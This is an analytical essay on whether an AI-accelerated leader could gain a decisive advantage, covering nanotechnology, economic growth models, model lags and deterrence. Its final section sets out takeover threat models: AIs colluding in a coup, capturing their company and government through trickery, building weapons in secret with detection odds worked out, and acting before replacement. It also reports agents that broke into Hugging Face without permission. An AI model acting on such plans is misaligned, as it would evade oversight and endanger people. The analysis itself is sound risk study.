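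*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange of letters between the two. Smalley now accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but argued that they need water, which would rule out many of the strong materials Drexler wanted to build with. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* makes a related objection, that anything able to control reactions so closely would have to be much like an enzyme. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler answered in 2004 that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the argument about water.

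Drexler was right that controlled chemical reactions don't require water. Chemists carry out many without it, including those used to make computer chips. This removes an objection to the machine he proposed, but someone still has to build it.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked at what happened when people tried. In the early 2000s a group led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle planned to place carbon atoms on a diamond surface one pair at a time, then build complex structures, then run many such tools at once, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030.

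Nearly all their work was theoretical. In one study they simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on the surface. The atoms bonded to the surface easily, but the tool tended to pull them off when it withdrew. With a germanium tip it failed four times out of five, and with a silicon tip it failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal found that result hard to believe, and only an experiment could have settled whether it was right.

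The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began in 2008 and gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few blurred images of the surface. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it and move it back. They had more success with silicon, where they made a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, nobody in the project placed even one pair of carbon atoms on diamond.

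Other kinds of nanotechnology have made more progress. Researchers have folded DNA into boxes and flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. But Moriarty told titotal that 33 years after IBM researchers first used a microscope to arrange single atoms on a surface, nobody had used that kind of microscope to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if it is possible at all. To fit sixty years of work into two, research would have to go thirty times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, that is possible only if thinking takes up at least 97% of the time, and Moriarty's ten months suggest a much lower share. However, the current rate is a poor baseline, because hardly anyone has worked on the problem since about 2013. A government that paid for a thousand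 laboratories might cut the sixty years a great deal even without AI. Past forecasts are no better a guide. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, replied to titotal that the real question is whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He put the chance at about 50%, but admitted that he had more or less made up the number. titotal thought they probably could not. Both were at least 95% sure that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium is possible, though both doubted that such machines would use diamond.

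titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about laboratories. titotal argued that people in a laboratory work at human speed, and that replacing them would mean building an automated laboratory, which would take people several years. Kokotajlo thought that people could do the physical work under the AI's direction, and that a million superintelligences with a cooperative country behind them could automate a laboratory in a year or two. The automated laboratories of 2026 give some support to both views, since they run day and night but still need people to clear jams.

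Kokotajlo was imagining AIs that worked openly with a country's help, and accepted that a secret project would be significantly harder. He also thought that if nanotechnology took ten years or more, the superintelligences would probably find a better way to take over first.

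## Could the rest of the world keep up?

If a leader and its rivals all speed up equally, a six-month head start is still six months long, but the leader makes more progress in that time. How much more depends on the kind of work. Measured at the pace of research before the speedup, the leader could be years ahead in theoretical work but only months ahead in anything it has to test or build.

### What is a six-month head start worth?

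| Activity | Assumed pace | Value of a six-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Ten times normal speed | Five years of ordinary progress |
| Testing with better equipment | Twice normal speed | One year of ordinary progress |
| Tests that nobody can hurry | Normal speed | Six months of ordinary progress |
| AI software | Efficiency doubles every month | 64 times the efficiency |
| Automated industry | Output doubles every year | 1.4 times the output |

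Most projects combine several of these. A weapon might ordinarily need three years of thinking and then three years of testing. If thinking were ten times as fast and testing twice as fast, the project would take about 22 months instead of six years. A six-month head start would then equal about 20 months of ordinary work, compared with 60 months if testing were also ten times as fast. The leader would also have only six months to make enough copies and use them before others had the weapon too.

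A longer head start matters a good deal in industry. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a state with a two-year head start has four times its rival's production. It would also need no workers to make its weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them, so a small country could outgun a much more populous one. But if the rival follows the same path two years later, the ratio stays at four to one. It rises only if the growth rate increases or the rival has some further disadvantage.

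### Do leads shrink when progress speeds up?

Some people expect AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors and nobody far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the speed but argued that one project could still gain a decisive lead. He thought a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the past three centuries. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, for example, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress is 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, about four months should be. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could get that far ahead.

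A few months later he noticed a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Imagine two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Two AI projects would behave like this if each relied only on its own secret discoveries. If they get most of their ideas from public research, the lead in time shrinks, as it would if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

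Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, which is a three-year lead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the rest of the world could rediscover those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be very hard unless one project did a large share of the important research. He guessed that 30% would probably be enough.

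This correction may matter less than he thought. The leader still has its 300 ideas, and if those are enough to defeat a rival, it only needs to use them before the four months are up. One reader asked whether the lead in ideas was the better measure, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might be. The leader could turn its ideas into a cyberattack within four months, but it could hardly build a new kind of interceptor in that time.

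### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In his essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers a country that gains a decisive advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone. He assumes that once AI and robots can do all the work, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Output then follows the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times output, so the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles.

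Suppose two blocs neither trade with nor copy each other. One starts with 60% of the world's output and grows at 6% a year, while the other starts with 40% and grows at 4%.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller bloc reaches an output of 60 after eight years and four months, and from then on it repeats the larger bloc's history. Like the second car, it never falls further behind in time, but the gap in output grows because the larger bloc's last few years are so productive.

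The equation makes the larger bloc's output infinite two months after the date in the last row, which can't happen, but the argument holds without infinite output. If growth stopped accelerating once output was doubling every year, the larger bloc would eventually have about 320 times the smaller one's output. The ratio would be about 18 if growth stopped accelerating once output was doubling every two years.

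Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, though over generations, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

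No country is self-sufficient, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months. This assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output, but a leader that lost its only supplier of an essential machine might lose more than its rivals.

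Potential partners also have a reason to hesitate. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson expects a shared ideology or a strong government to hold such a group together.

Davidson also asks whether one company could do it. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. To overtake the $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world, it would have to double its machinery every month. If the machinery doubled once a year, which is Forethought's estimate for early robot factories, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after those nine months. Davidson thought such a takeover unlikely, but later added that it was more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously by then.

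### How fast can a follower copy?

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can buy the product and take it apart. Sometimes they can learn enough from an announcement. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing the model with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing.

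Davidson also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could make a lot of money by directing German workers in German factories. The robots those workers built would be in Germany, and so would the next generation that those robots built. He concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, which would mean blocking many profitable sales.

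Kokotajlo doubts that rivals could keep up by copying the leader. People leak secrets and spy on each other at human speed, so research could go ten times faster without leaks becoming ten times as common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. If rival engineers need two years to buy a machine, work out how it was made and build their own, a leader moving at ten times normal speed will have made twenty years of progress at the normal rate by the time they finish.

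That argument is strong if the followers have no good AI. If their AI also makes copying ten times faster, they finish in about ten weeks, and the copy is only two years of ordinary progress out of date. Real followers would probably fall between these two cases, because their AI would be worse than the leader's and they would still have to build factories.

Slow experiments make copying more valuable. A leader might need ten rounds of testing to find a design that works, while a follower who has seen the finished product may need only two to get its own version working. The more failed experiments a technology requires, the more of them a follower can usually skip by knowing which design succeeded. Copying is not always this easy, and physicists spent years trying to match sapphire measurements made in Moscow. The leader can protect a purely intellectual advantage more easily, by keeping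 its best model in its own data centre and selling nothing that reveals how the model works.

Keeping such a secret costs money. Kokotajlo thought in 2019 that a leading project could run for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. A government could still afford this, but a private company would find it much harder now that it has to pay for far larger data centres.

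### RAND's model of a runaway lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when an economic lead grows and when it fades. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the first two gaps:

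dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

Here x is the gap in AI quality and z is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. λₓ is negative if the follower tends to catch up in quality. A value of −0.14, for example, halves the gap in about five years if nothing else affects it. λ_z is the equivalent for use. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how much more widely it uses AI as the AI improves.

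The lead keeps growing if λₓ + λ_z is above zero or if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. For example, when both λs are −0.2, λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is only 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the lead grows, even though the follower is good at copying.

Sytsma finds three routes to a runaway lead:

- In an intelligence explosion, λₓ is positive because better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.
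- In a "development flywheel", wide use produces data that improve the AI, and the better AI attracts still wider use.
- In a "hardware moat", the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it run more AI and earn still more.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and counted how often the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

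| Length of the head start | 100-fold gap, if investment adjusts quickly | 100-fold gap, if investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In about a fifth of the simulations, the two blocs moved back towards equality. In another 16% to 38%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Even making the head start eight times as long raised the share of simulations with a 100-fold gap by less than 20 percentage points.

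These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion, which helps explain why 96% of the 100-fold gaps involved one. Sytsma had no data for β and ρ and used the whole range from 0 to 1. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and does what its owners want, and it leaves out alliances.

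A shorter version of *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports that, even with assumptions that favour runaway leads, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though a few simulations took only three years. A leader might be able to defeat its rival long before it was 100 times as rich, but the model can't show when, because it tracks income and leaves out military power.

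Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. Strong measures that restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of those with one. Countries that make essential parts would therefore have substantial power over a leader that needed more hardware, but much less over one that could keep improving its software on its existing chips.

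### How far behind are the followers today?

Current gaps between AI models are several months long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best models that companies let customers use but not download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

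Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average of four months in the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The lag is longer in hacking, which matters more for a decisive lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months by Britain's AI Security Institute. An earlier comparison on 17 tests, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

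These figures show that several developers can now build nearly the best AI, and that leads have so far been short. But they are a poor guide to the gap during an intelligence explosion, which could be larger or smaller. They cover only models that companies have released, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Followers have also been able to study the leaders' products, which they couldn't do if a leader stopped releasing its best models. But a rival may also have a private model that is better than anything it gives away.

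If progress were ten times faster and the lag stayed at 93 days, the follower would be behind by about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A follower with an equally good model would also need chips to run it. Mowshowitz observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most work, a country's economic power will depend heavily on how much AI it can run. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run about a tenth as many AI researchers.

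### Would a rival wait to fall behind?

Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his argument, but a rival that is losing an economic race may not accept defeat peacefully. A rival with nuclear weapons can make an invasion too dangerous without matching the leader's factories. To overcome this deterrent, the leader would have to disable or intercept almost every warhead, and it would be hard to test either ability without rivals noticing.

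Nuclear threats would probably prevent a quick conquest, but they work much less well against growth. Few governments would start a nuclear war because another country was building robots quickly. A leader could therefore outgrow its rivals for years without giving them a clear reason to attack, and use the time to develop defences against their missiles, so deterrence might not prevent a slow conquest.

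Rivals might act earlier and with less force. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The threat is believable because data centres are large, fragile and dependent on power lines.

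The historical record only partly supports this. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when Iraq could do little to retaliate. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. The United States never attacked the Soviet programme while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. States seem more willing to strike weak countries than strong ones, and today's leaders in AI, the United States and China, are both strong.

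A rival would also have to know when to act. Satellites can detect mines, robot factories and missile tests, which take years to produce a decisive advantage, but not software becoming thirty times better on chips that are already running. The software feedback loop, which could produce a lead fastest, would therefore give outsiders the least warning. A rival with good spies might learn of the progress in time, but one without that information might assume the worst and attack a project that was no threat.

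More openness could reduce that danger. In *AI 2040*, a policy plan that Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, he and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project imagine the United States and China making their AI research highly transparent to each other. Such a deal would eventually have to cover other countries. Binder argues that even if both powers agreed not to build an automated economy, they would still have to stop everyone else from importing or developing the robots and AI needed for one.

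### Could people keep up with an AI?

People can't make their own brains faster, so they would fall further behind a self-improving AI every month. But they own the chips, power stations and laboratories, and they would probably have other AIs almost as good as the leading one. If the best rival AI were three months behind, people could use it to check the leader's work, repair software flaws and look for suspicious orders.

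This would help only if the other AIs were on their side. Copies of one model would probably share its aims, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had cooperated without permission. Kokotajlo imagines something like a coup, in which powerful AI systems join to overturn the existing order. So a world with many equally capable AIs could be well protected against any one of them and still be in danger if they all acted together.

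He also doubts that a takeover would begin as a war between a company and a government. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he pictures AIs taking over the company that built or bought them, and the company then gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery. An AI that succeeded would control a state's laboratories, army and nuclear weapons, so it would have much less to invent.

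If an AI had to develop a weapon in secret, every physical step would carry some risk. If each of n steps has a probability d of alerting someone, and the steps are independent, the chance that nobody notices is

P = (1 − d)ⁿ

With a 5% risk of detection at each step, the AI would have about a 60% chance of completing ten steps unnoticed, but only an 8% chance of completing fifty. Better reasoning could let it skip some experiments, which would save time and help it stay hidden. An attacker that only needs to cause a catastrophe, which is Sotala's lower bar, may also need fewer steps.

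The risk of being noticed at each step depends on what people expect to see. An AI hiring strangers to mix chemicals in a rented building would look suspicious, but one that already managed a drug company's laboratories could order the same chemicals and call it medical research. If that cut the risk to 0.1% a step, the chance of completing fifty steps unnoticed would be about 95%. Hiding an experiment's purpose can be much easier than hiding the experiment, as in the Manhattan Project, where most workers did not know what they were making.

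Until robots can do the work, an AI also needs people to repair its cooling systems, run its power stations and make replacement chips. If it killed most of them, its own computers would soon shut down. This protects people considerably from sudden extermination, but less from an AI that tried to rule them, since it could pay or threaten enough workers to keep the machinery going. The protection would also weaken as companies built more robots, and it might not last long if Denain and Rivière are right that factories could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

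Meanwhile, people would come to depend on the AI. A company can switch off a model that only writes its code and lose some money, but a country can't as easily switch off one that runs its hospitals, electricity grid and army, even if officials have begun to distrust it.

Nuclear weapons would be a poor threat against such a system. It would have no population to protect and might have copies in many countries. Destroying its data centres could also destroy the cities and power stations around them. While the system still relied on human industry, it would have reasons to avoid a nuclear war. Once it no longer did, the threat would work only if people could find and destroy nearly all of its computers.

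People would do better to act early, when shutting down the AI would cause little disruption and it would have little power to resist. But they would have the least evidence against it then, and an AI planning a takeover would try to keep them from getting more. The AI might also have to act early, because its developer could replace it with a newer model that had different aims.
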